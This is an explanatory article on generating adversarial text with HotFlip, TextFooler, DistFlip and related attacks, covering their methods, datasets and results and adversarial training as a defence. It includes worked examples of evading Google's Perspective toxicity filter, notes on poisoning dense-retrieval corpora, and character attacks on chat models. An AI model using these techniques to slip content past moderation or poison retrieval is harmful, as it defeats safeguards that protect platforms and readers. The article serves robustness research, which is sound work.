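# Generating adversarial text with gradients, search and sampling: HotFlip, Metropolis-Hastings substitution and universal triggers

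## What an attack on a text model consists of

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In text, the alteration may be a mistyped letter, a synonym or a few extra words at the front. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical case. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes) labelled a sentence about the 100th birthday of Soweto, the South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. Changing one letter, so that "mood" became "mooP", made the classifier label the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence.

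Spammers have an interest in adversarial text because it can get a message past a filter. Developers and researchers also produce it, mostly to find out where a model fails and to train a more robust one. The modern wave of research began in 2013 with work on images, and Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, credit a 2016 paper by Papernot with extending the idea to text. But Ebrahimi and colleagues point to earlier attacks on simple spam classifiers, from 2004 and 2005. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model.

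### Tokens, vectors and gradients

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token can be a character, a word or a piece of a word. Characters can represent any string, but they produce long sequences. Words produce shorter sequences, but a word-level model usually replaces any word outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. Most current language models use pieces of words, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture presents as combining the coverage of characters with the efficiency of words. Common words stay whole and rare ones are split. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course, "undoubtedly" is one token while "beeaaaach" splits into several. The choice matters to an attacker because a typo that changes one token in a character-level model may turn a whole word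 into the "unknown" token in a word-level one.

Each token then becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Zettlemoyer, in *Word Embeddings*, uses a vocabulary of 500,000 words as an illustration, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give 10,000 to 50,000 as the usual range. One-hot vectors carry no information about meaning, since any two of them differ in the same way. So the model multiplies the one-hot vector by a matrix that has one column per token, which picks out that token's column. This column is the token's embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that the model learned in training. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. In Jurafsky and Martin's plot, the neighbours of "sweet" include "honey", "candy" and "chocolate".

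The network uses the embeddings to compute a probability for each possible answer. The loss, written J(x, y) for an input x with correct answer y, measures how wrong those probabilities are. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 5.3 when it is 0.5%.

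The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly with the others held fixed. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to look for changes to the input that would raise the loss. The attacker can compute this gradient for the embeddings or, one step further back, for the one-hot vectors.

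Images are fairly easy to attack. A pixel in an ordinary picture has 256 levels of brightness, and a viewer does not notice a shift of one or two. The attacker moves every pixel a tiny step in the direction given by the gradient, and together these steps can change the classifier's answer. Huq and Pervin describe the general method as adding a perturbation δ, smaller than some threshold ε, to the input x so that the classifier F no longer returns the correct label y: F(x + δ) ≠ y.

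Text can't be changed in such small steps. Moving a little of the 1 in a one-hot vector to another position gives a mixture that is 98% "perfect" and 2% "spotless", which can't be written as text. Moving the embedding slightly is no better, because the new point lies between words, and rounding it to the nearest word will usually give back the original word. Ebrahimi and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that added noise to embeddings, which was useful in training but never produced an actual sentence. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) list the same obstacle as the first of two that make text hard to attack, the second being that the results tend to read badly. The gradient still indicates which direction is harmful, but it only describes the area close to the starting point, and the attacker has to jump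 a whole token at a time.

Text also differs from images in that a reader can see every change, and changing one word may change the correct answer. When "good" is replaced with "bad" in "this was a good movie", a sentiment classifier correctly switches from positive to negative.

### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable parts. Each attack combines a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. In the paper's example, a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack called TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the review negative with 100% confidence.

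The goal function determines from the victim model's output whether an attack has succeeded. For the film review, the goal is any label other than the correct one. For a translation system, it could be a drop in translation quality or the appearance of a particular word.

The transformation generates the candidates. TextFooler takes each word in turn and lists its neighbours in an embedding space, such as "Spotless" for "Perfect". Ordinary embeddings are a poor source of synonyms because opposites also occur in similar contexts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "fast" and "slow". TextFooler therefore uses embeddings adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes merely related words apart. Other attacks take their candidates from a thesaurus or from the predictions of a language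 model. Character-level attacks may imitate typing errors, swap in look-alike letters, or allow any character.

Constraints rule out some candidates. "Dreadful performance by the actor" would also flip the label, but it isn't an adversarial example because it changes the meaning of the review. TextFooler requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and close enough to it in the embedding space. A separate model that turns sentences into vectors must also give the new sentence a vector similar to the original's. The TextAttack version doesn't allow changes to stop words, the small grammatical words such as "by" and "the". These constraints are automatic substitutes for human judgement about meaning, and they accept many candidates that a human would reject.

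The last component is the search method, which chooses which candidates to try and in what order. TextFooler ranks the words of the review by their influence on the classifier's output, then works down the list and replaces each word with the most damaging substitute until the label changes.

The division is useful mainly because it prevents mistaken comparisons between search methods. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) define the search space as everything that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. They found that papers introducing a new search method often also changed the search space. When such a paper reports more successful attacks, the search may be better or the constraints may just be looser, and the success rate alone cannot settle which. Readers and writers of attack results should therefore want all four parts stated.

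### Access, aims and scope

How an attacker can search depends on what they can observe. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Each run of the victim model on a candidate text is called a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes.

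A black-box attacker receives either the model's probabilities or only its chosen answer, and the probabilities are far more informative. Suppose that replacing "performance" with "acting" lowered the probability of "positive" in the film review from 99% to 80%. An attacker who receives probabilities would know that the change had helped, keep it, and look for another. Yoo and colleagues use this kind of score, 1 minus the probability of the correct class, which here rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Under hard-label access, the attacker receives only the chosen answer, which is "positive" both before and after the change, so the score stays at 0 until an attack succeeds.

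Black-box access is closer to the position of an outsider attacking a commercial product, but white-box tests also have practical value. A model's developers have white-box access anyway, and Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks with full knowledge of the model expose much larger weaknesses. An outsider can also build an attack on their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on the victim model too.

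An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, and the usual way to get one is to raise the loss on the correct answer. A targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer, so the attacker lowers the loss on that answer instead. With two classes there is no difference, as Roth and colleagues note: a positive review that is not rated positive is rated negative. With four news topics there are three ways to be wrong, and a targeted attack accepts only one of them. Outside classification the targets can be quite specific. In the survey's running example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence makes a translation system write "22°C" in the German one. (A constraint on meaning would rule that edit out, since the two temperatures differ.)

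Most attacks are input-specific. The swap of "Perfect" for "Spotless" was found for one review, and the search starts again for the next. A universal attack looks for a trigger, a fixed sequence of tokens that causes a chosen error when added to any input of a given kind. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to take universal attacks more seriously. Someone can find a trigger once and share it with people who have no access to the model and no technical skill. And because a trigger doesn't depend on the details of one sentence, it can reveal something about the general patterns that a model has learned.

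### How many altered texts there are

Attacks search for an altered text because there are usually too many to try them all. In a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, every word can either stay as it is or be replaced by one of its substitutes. That makes T + 1 options per word and (T + 1)^W combinations. One of these is the original text, so there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts.

A program can run the classifier on every altered version of the five-word film review. With "by" and "the" frozen and ten substitutes for each of the other three words, there are 11³ − 1 = 1,330 of them. For a 20-word sentence with ten substitutes for each word, there are 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Testing them all at a million queries per second would take about 21 million years. Constraints reduce the number, but not by enough. If only one text in a billion met them, more than 600 billion would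 remain.

There are far fewer versions to check when an attack changes only a few words. The same 20-word sentence has only 200 versions with exactly one word replaced, 19,000 with two and 1.14 million with three. Brute force will therefore find a weakness that one word exposes, but it becomes hopeless when fooling the model takes several changes together. Practical search methods examine a tiny part of the space, using hints about where to look next. Yoo and colleagues point out that such methods cannot guarantee the best solution. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an adversarial example may well exist in the part that the search never visited.

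### The tasks and the datasets

Most of the experiments on these methods draw on five public datasets, all of them collected by 2016.

AG News is a topic classification dataset. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, assembled it from the titles and descriptions of news articles in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. The average item has 45 words or 219 characters, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016). If each word can be kept or replaced with one of ten substitutes, an item of that length has about 7 × 10⁴⁶ altered versions. There are roughly 15,000 ways to change just one of its characters, using an alphabet of 70.

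Two datasets of film reviews are used for sentiment classification. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of 11,855 single sentences. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues had three people rate each of the 215,154 phrases in these sentences (*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, 2013). IMDB consists of whole reviews, which are longer and express strong opinions. It has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, according to Stanford University's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page.

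In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, has 570,152 such pairs. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowd workers photo captions as premises and asked them to write the hypotheses. If the caption is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and a sentence about puppies chasing a stick is neutral. Hypotheses average only 8.3 tokens, so changing one word alters a large share of the text. In a check of about a tenth of the corpus, individual annotators agreed with the majority label 89% of the time. This disagreement makes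 it harder to say whether an altered sentence has kept its correct label. SNLI is still used with large language models, for instance in *Lost in Inference* (2024).

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading comprehension with 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer is always a span, a stretch of words in the passage. The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?", for example, is "gravity". An attacker tries to make the model pick a different span, possibly one that the attacker has added to the passage.

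### Three families of methods

Methods for finding adversarial text fall into three families, which address different problems. Gradient-based methods, for which HotFlip is the model, are for attackers who can read the victim model's weights, and they try to find the most harmful edit without testing every one. Universal triggers belong to this family and extend the problem from one input to every input. Gradient-free search over word substitutions is for attackers who have only the model's outputs and need to find a damaging combination of words in a manageable number of queries. Sampling with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a general statistical technique from the 1950s, aims to find text that fools the model and still reads like something a person would write. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that a victim model can easily learn to recognise garbled sentences, so garbled examples make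 both a weaker attack and poorer training data.

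## How HotFlip scores every possible change with one gradient

An average AG News item has about 15,000 one-character variants, and running the classifier on each would show which one increases the loss most. HotFlip instead estimates the increase for every variant from one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the classifier on the original text and computes the loss, and the backward pass works back through the network to compute the gradient.

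### The estimate for one flip

Suppose that the character a at some position becomes b. In the one-hot vector for that position, the entry for a falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. If the rates given by the gradient stayed constant over the whole step, removing a would change the loss by −∂J/∂x(a) and adding b would change it by ∂J/∂x(b). Together:

change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

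For example, if the rate at the end of "mood" were 0.4 for "d" and 2.1 for "P", the estimate for "mooP" would be +1.7. The gradient has an entry for every character of the alphabet at every position, including characters the text doesn't have there, so one gradient covers every possible flip. The attacker takes the flip with the largest estimate. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it uses the slope of the loss at the starting point and ignores how the slope changes further on.

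The embeddings give the same number. Write e_a and e_b for the embeddings of the two tokens, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The model gets an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, so the chain rule of calculus makes ∂J/∂x(b) equal to the dot product e_b · g (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). The estimate is therefore

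(e_b − e_a) · g

This score is the distance the flip moves the embedding in the direction the loss rises fastest, multiplied by the steepness of the rise. One matrix multiplication gives e_b · g for the whole vocabulary. At a single position, e_a · g is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their order, but it matters when the attacker compares flips at different positions. The formula works for characters, words and pieces of words. By averaging g over many texts, the attacker can also use it to find universal triggers.

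### An example in which the estimate picks the wrong word

A toy classifier shows how the estimate can go wrong. It takes one word, whose embedding has two numbers, x and y, and computes the score z = 1 + 2·tanh(x) + y. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and levels off at −1 and 1. A positive score means the correct class is the more probable of the two classes, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−z).

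The current word is at (0, 0), where the score is 1, the correct class has a probability of 73% and the gradient of the loss is (−0.54, −0.27). For candidate A, at (−2, 0), the estimated change in loss is −2 × −0.54 = +1.08. The table gives all three candidates.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change | Probability of correct class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | +1.08 | +0.95 | 28% |
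| B | (−0.5, −1.5) | +0.67 | +1.33 | 19% |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.13 | −0.10 | 81% |

The estimate ranks A first, although B raises the loss more. For A, it assumes that the score keeps falling at its initial rate and drops by 4, but tanh levels off and the score falls by only 1.93. For B, it predicts the drop in score almost exactly but underestimates the rise in loss, because the loss climbs more steeply as the classifier becomes more wrong. At B, a small drop in the score raises the loss about three times as fast as at the starting point.

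The estimate did identify the two harmful candidates, so an attacker can keep the candidates with the highest estimates and run the model on each to get its true loss. In the toy case, two forward passes show that B is better. Rescoring the top 50 flips of a news item takes 50 passes, far fewer than 15,000.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) measured this error on a real model in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. They made the most promising flip in every word of a German test set and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the estimates varied less than the true values. The researchers concluded that the gradient is good enough for ranking. But they compared totals for whole sentences, and long sentences probably have larger totals on both measures,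 so the figure doesn't directly show how well the estimate ranks different flips within one sentence. The result also comes from a small translation model and may not hold for a large language model.

### Insertions, deletions and longer edits

HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of flips. In the victim model, each word has a fixed number of slots, with padding after the last letter. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips, because the fourth slot changes from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t". Deleting the first letter of "ships" moves every later letter one slot to the left, so it takes five flips: "s" to "h", "h" to "i", "i" to "p", "p" to "s", and the last "s" to padding. The estimate for the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

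An edit made of many flips would have an advantage in this ranking because its sum has more terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the length of the vector that represents the edit. Each flip puts one −1 and one +1 into that vector, so N flips give it a length of √(2N). That is 1.41 for an ordinary flip, 2 for "pas!t" and 3.16 for "hips". In the translation study, they tried two ways of normalising and found that neither had much impact.

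Most texts need more than one edit. A greedy search makes the best edit, computes a new gradient for the altered text, and repeats. It needs the new gradient because each edit changes the effect of the others. Beam search keeps the b best partial results at each step instead of one, so an edit that looks second best at first can still end up in the final text.

With beam width b and a budget of r edits, HotFlip takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact scoring would run the classifier on every candidate at every step, which takes O(brL|V|) forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| characters. For an AG News item of 219 characters, with an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and a budget of 21 edits, HotFlip needs about 210 passes in each direction, while exact scoring needs about 3.2 million forward passes.

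Beam search also needs a way to rank partial results. The original method added up the estimates for all the edits made so far, which also added up their errors. The translation study by Ebrahimi and colleagues used the true loss of the text as edited so far, plus the estimate for the next edit only. This worked better and needed no extra computation, since the forward pass already computes the true loss.

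### The test on AG News

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that combines a convolutional network with an LSTM. The convolutional network detects short runs of letters and is used to build a vector for each word from its characters. The LSTM then reads the word vectors in order, carrying information from word to word. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters. It could not turn one vocabulary word into another, because such a change is more likely to alter the meaning.

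The researchers attacked a tenth of the test set. For more than 90% of these items, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. When the threshold was 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about nine in an item of average length. The "mooP" example, which changes only one letter, is therefore unusually easy. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. Greedy search was less effective than beam search, especially at high confidence.

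HotFlip also did much better than an attack without gradients, but that attack was a weak baseline because it only tried random character changes. The translation study gives a fuller comparison, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The French-to-English system scored 37.54 on clean text. When Ebrahimi and colleagues inserted a character into every word, the score fell to 4.74 with insertions chosen by gradient and to 4.85 with random ones. In German, swapping neighbouring letters at random did slightly more harm than swapping them by gradient. Almost any change breaks such a fragile system, so an untargeted attack is a poor test of a search method.

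The gradient made a large difference when the attack had a specific aim. To remove one chosen word from the English translation of a French sentence, the gradient-based attack changed 1.9 characters on average and made about 2,300 queries, compared with 7.7 characters and 8,900 queries for random edits. Despite making fewer queries, the gradient-based attack took about as long to run, because it also has to do backward passes and sort the estimates.

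An attack of this kind succeeds only if people can still read the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 600 news items to crowd workers, and at least three people judged each item. Half of the items were adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones, so about nine wrong characters lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points.

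The edits affect the classifier more because it builds a vector for any string of letters, even one that is not a word. After one edit, that vector often lies closer to other words than to the original. The nearest neighbours of "loral", made from "local", are "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals". A word-level model would get no meaning from "loral", but it would not mistake it for a different word.

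### Training on the attack

HotFlip is fast enough for adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model as it learns and adds the altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues used only flips, since insertions and deletions take many times longer to score. They computed one gradient per text and made all the best flips at once, changing up to 20% of the characters.

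They compared the result with two alternatives: adding noise to the embeddings, as earlier work had done, and adding random character changes.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip examples gave the most protection, more than twice as much as noise on embeddings. Random typos barely helped. The improvement on clean text is less certain because it amounts to about 47 of the 7,600 test items, which could be partly luck in a single training run.

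Even after this training, the attack succeeded on more than two thirds of the items, mainly because the test used a stronger attack than the training did. In training, every flip came from the same gradient, computed on the original text. The test attack used beam search, which computed a new gradient after each flip and could find flips that work well together. Beam search would be too slow to run on every training text. Ebrahimi and colleagues note the same problem in image recognition, where the strongest attacks take too much computation to use in training but can break models trained on weaker ones.

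A test that uses the training attack can therefore make a defence look better than it is. For the translation system, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the training attack even faster by choosing the best edit for each word independently, and training took only three times as long as usual. On French, the trained system scored 31.94 under attack, compared with 5.36 for the ordinary one, and it lost almost nothing on clean text. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, which may be why this result looks much better than the one on AG News. The training also helped with keyboard typos, raising the score from 12.12 to 31.18, but not with a more extreme kind of random noise, on which the system scored only 7.78.

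HotFlip training generates new examples for each batch of training texts, so the examples target the current version of the model. Attacking a finished model once and retraining on the results takes less compute. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) compared the two approaches for attacks that substitute synonyms. Generating new examples at every step produced substantially more robust models. Attacking once did no better than adding four to eight randomly substituted versions of each training text, which was ten times faster. Random changes therefore helped with synonyms, although random character changes had helped very little on AG News.

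### Flipping words

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried the method on a word-level sentiment classifier, using film reviews from SST. They allowed a flip only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They also ruled out stop words and swaps between forms of the same word. With one or two flips per review, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

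The formula helps explain why the figure is only 2%. The estimated change in loss is (e_b − e_a) · g, and the similarity constraint keeps e_b close to e_a. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means a distance of 0.63, compared with 1.41 for unrelated words. So the constraint removes most candidates and leaves those that change the loss least, at least if the model's own embeddings also put such words close together. The limit of two flips also prevents many small effects from adding up. The 2% therefore applies to this narrow search space, not to word-level classifiers in general.

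Some of the 41 are still revealing. One reviewer wrote that "enigma" is a good name for a film so "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier rate this negative review as positive. Other changes are doubtful even under these constraints, such as replacing "exudes none of the charm" with "infuses none of the charm", which isn't idiomatic English.

*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same estimate to find word changes that keep the loss low instead of raising it. It generates training examples for a dialogue system that has to recognise requests it can't handle. The method takes a valid request, finds its most important word, and replaces it with a dissimilar word for which the estimated change in loss is among the lowest. The request now means something else, but the classifier still puts it in the old class, so it makes a hard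 example of an unsupported request. On a set of English voice commands, with only a quarter of the request types known in training, this raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) to about 79, from about 70 for the best earlier method.

### Rescoring and distillation

*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks on a classifier for toxic comments, describes two improvements on HotFlip. One is the exact rescoring needed in the toy example, used in a version called HotFlip+. This version uses the gradient to discard weak flips, then runs the classifier on many of the others and keeps the ones that actually lower the toxicity score.

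The other is distillation, which means training one network to imitate a slower procedure. The researchers ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded each flip. They trained a small network, DistFlip, to predict from a text which character to flip and what to replace it with. DistFlip needs no search and no gradient from the victim.

| Attack | Flips needed | Flips needed, easier 85% of comments | Time per attack (DistFlip = 1) |
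|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| DistFlip, trained on HotFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |

The harder 15% of comments consist mostly of repeated profanities, each of which needs its own flip. On the rest, greedy search was almost as good as a beam of 10, so the wider beam helps much only on difficult texts. Rescoring improved the result on both groups but took nearly three times as much computation as the wider beam. An attacker with one important text would probably choose HotFlip+, while someone who needs thousands of examples would choose DistFlip.

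Because DistFlip doesn't need access to the victim, it also works as a black-box attack. Gil and colleagues used it on Google's Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a comment is. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer rated them toxic, which took 5.0 flips on average, and then sent them to Google. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost their "toxic" label. Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" in "This article sucks woo woo wooooooo" lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.22. The 42% includes comments that ended up as "uncertain", with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so a moderator who reviews uncertain cases would still see some of them. The changes hardly affected human annotators, who rated 89.8% of the original comments and 87.6% of the altered ones as toxic.

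### Current language models

Most current language models have gradients for tokens, which are pieces of words, and HotFlip can still be used to swap one whole token for another. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) used this attack to test a defence that forbids negative weights in parts of the network. The model was T5-small, a summarisation model with about 60 million parameters. The attack picks the five positions with the largest gradients and, at each one, the token with the highest e_b · g. If a degradation of more than 10% counts as a success, the attack succeeded on 69% of 100 articles with the original model, 63% with an ordinary fine-tuned model and 19% with the defended model.

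The drop may make the defence look stronger than it is. According to Cooper and colleagues, the defence works at least partly by shrinking the gradients that HotFlip relies on. An attack could then fail either because harmful edits have become rare or because the gradient no longer points to the ones that remain. Testing the same edits without using gradients, or reusing edits that fooled the undefended model, would help separate the two explanations.

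Attackers can also use HotFlip against search engines that compare embeddings, by planting a passage designed to come up for many queries. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports cutting the time to make one such passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes. The attack worked on various systems, but less well on more recent ones, and it transferred poorly to systems whose weights the attacker could not read.

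Changing single characters is harder, because a model that reads pieces of words has no one-hot vector for a character and therefore no gradient for one. A typo can also change the number of tokens. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one token, and "bosfon", which is three ("bo", "sf" and "on"). Its attack, CWBA, instead replaces pieces of words so that the result looks like a typo. It picks the words with the largest gradients and splits each into at least three pieces. It then represents the middle pieces as mixtures of tokens and adjusts the mixtures in small steps by following the gradient. Penalties favour pieces that look like the original and have the same length, as in "econ0my". Finally, CWBA replaces each mixture with a real token.

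On AG News, CWBA reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1% to 3.2%. The gradient helped most in choosing which words to attack. When Liu and colleagues picked the words at random instead, accuracy fell only to 54.2%. The edits were more noticeable than HotFlip's, and people's accuracy on the altered news items fell from 90.3% to 80.8%. CWBA also has a complication that HotFlip doesn't, because the victim model tokenizes the finished text again. This split 31.2% of the altered words into different tokens from those the attack had chosen, although most of these words still fooled the classifier.

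*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, an attack that uses only the model's outputs and doesn't need its weights. Charmer puts a space at each position in turn to find the 20 where the loss changes most, tries every character at those positions, keeps the best edit, and repeats. Against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on 98.5% of items, averaging 3.7 edits and about 9 seconds per item. In the same comparison, CWBA succeeded on 86.7%, averaging 15.7 edits and 174 seconds. A faster version of Charmer succeeded against Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open chat model from 2023, on 95.5% of film-review sentences, with an average of 2.55 edits.

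Training on Charmer's examples reduced the success rate of one-character attacks on BERT from 64% to 20%. Unlike HotFlip training on AG News, it also lowered accuracy on clean text, from 92.4% to 87.2%. It gave no protection against word substitutions. Defences that correct or absorb typos were easier to get around. One of them limited Charmer to a 0.96% success rate when the attack had to follow five restrictions, such as leaving each word's first and last letters unchanged. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted only the restriction to lowercase English letters, the rate rose to 98.09%.

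*OSCR-Attack* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to gradients for character attacks, using them to tune two matrices of numbers that represent the choice of insertions. A final step resolves conflicts and converts the matrices into characters. The attack can insert several characters at several positions at once, whereas HotFlip and Charmer make one edit at a time. In tests on three open large language models, its success rate was up to 21.45 percentage points higher than that of recent rivals, and it ran up to 3.66 times faster.

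The search matters because some current models can read text that has been heavily damaged at random. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted a random invisible character after every character of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, and with three invisible characters after each visible one it was 70.6%. Other models did worse. Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three. This noise doubles or quadruples the length of the text, whereas Charmer needed fewer than three well-chosen edits per sentence against the older and smaller Llama 2.

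## Searching for word substitutions without gradients

A spell checker in front of a classifier can undo many character edits. Replacing words with near-synonyms leaves every word correctly spelled, and an attacker with black-box access can choose the replacements by comparing the model's probabilities. An untargeted attack scores each text by 1 minus the probability of the correct class, and a targeted attack scores it by the probability of the target class. Unlike HotFlip's estimates, these scores are exact, but each one requires a query to the model. The attacker must therefore choose which substitutes to allow and which of the resulting texts to submit to the model.

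### Where the substitutes come from

WordNet, a lexical database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms. The sets are small, and many words, such as proper nouns, have no synonyms. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) swap names as well as synonyms. Their attack, PWWS, can replace a place name with another that never occurs in texts of the correct class. They regard this as a slight change in meaning, but changing the city in a news item changes the event it reports.

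HowNet describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) let one word replace another if a sense of each has the same sememes. On film reviews from SST, this gives about 11 substitutes per word, compared with 3 from WordNet. A 17-word sentence with 11 substitutes for every word instead of 3 would have about 130 million times as many altered versions to search. But the extra words are looser matches. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet has no synonym, while HowNet gives 63 substitutes, including "cake", "ham" and "popcorn".

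TextFooler takes up to 50 of a word's nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings as candidate substitutes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) takes the nearest eight and keeps the four to which a language model assigns the highest probability in the sentence. For "pie", this kind of search returns "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker", probably because "cobbler" can mean either a dessert or a person who mends shoes.

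An attacker can also mask the word and have a masked language model such as BERT fill the gap. The proposals suit the context but can change the meaning, since "superb" and "dull" both fit "The film was ___", so they need a separate check on meaning. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compared BERT's top five proposals with WordNet synonyms on IMDB reviews and found no significant difference in the success rate or the number of queries.

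### Greedy search with word importance ranking

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces TextFooler, which ranks words by how much the probability of the correct class falls when each one is deleted. It then works through the words one at a time, queries the model with every substitute that passes the constraints, and keeps the one that lowers that probability most. If several substitutes change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original.

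TextFooler changed three words to make an LSTM misclassify the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The table shows the steps of such an attack, using invented probabilities and assuming five acceptable substitutes for each word.

| Step | Queries so far | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 1 | 95% |
| Delete each of the 12 words in turn | 13 | 70% without "contrived", 80% without "totally", 85% without "situations", higher for the rest |
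| "contrived" becomes "engineered" | 18 | 78% |
| "totally" becomes "fully" | 23 | 62% |
| "situations" becomes "circumstances" | 28 | 46%, so the label changes |

Trying every combination of substitutes for the eight words that aren't stop words would take 1,679,615 queries. The ranking is only a rough guide, however. Deleting "contrived" leaves "impossibly situations", so part of the drop may come from the broken grammar. A word can also matter a lot and still have no harmful substitute.

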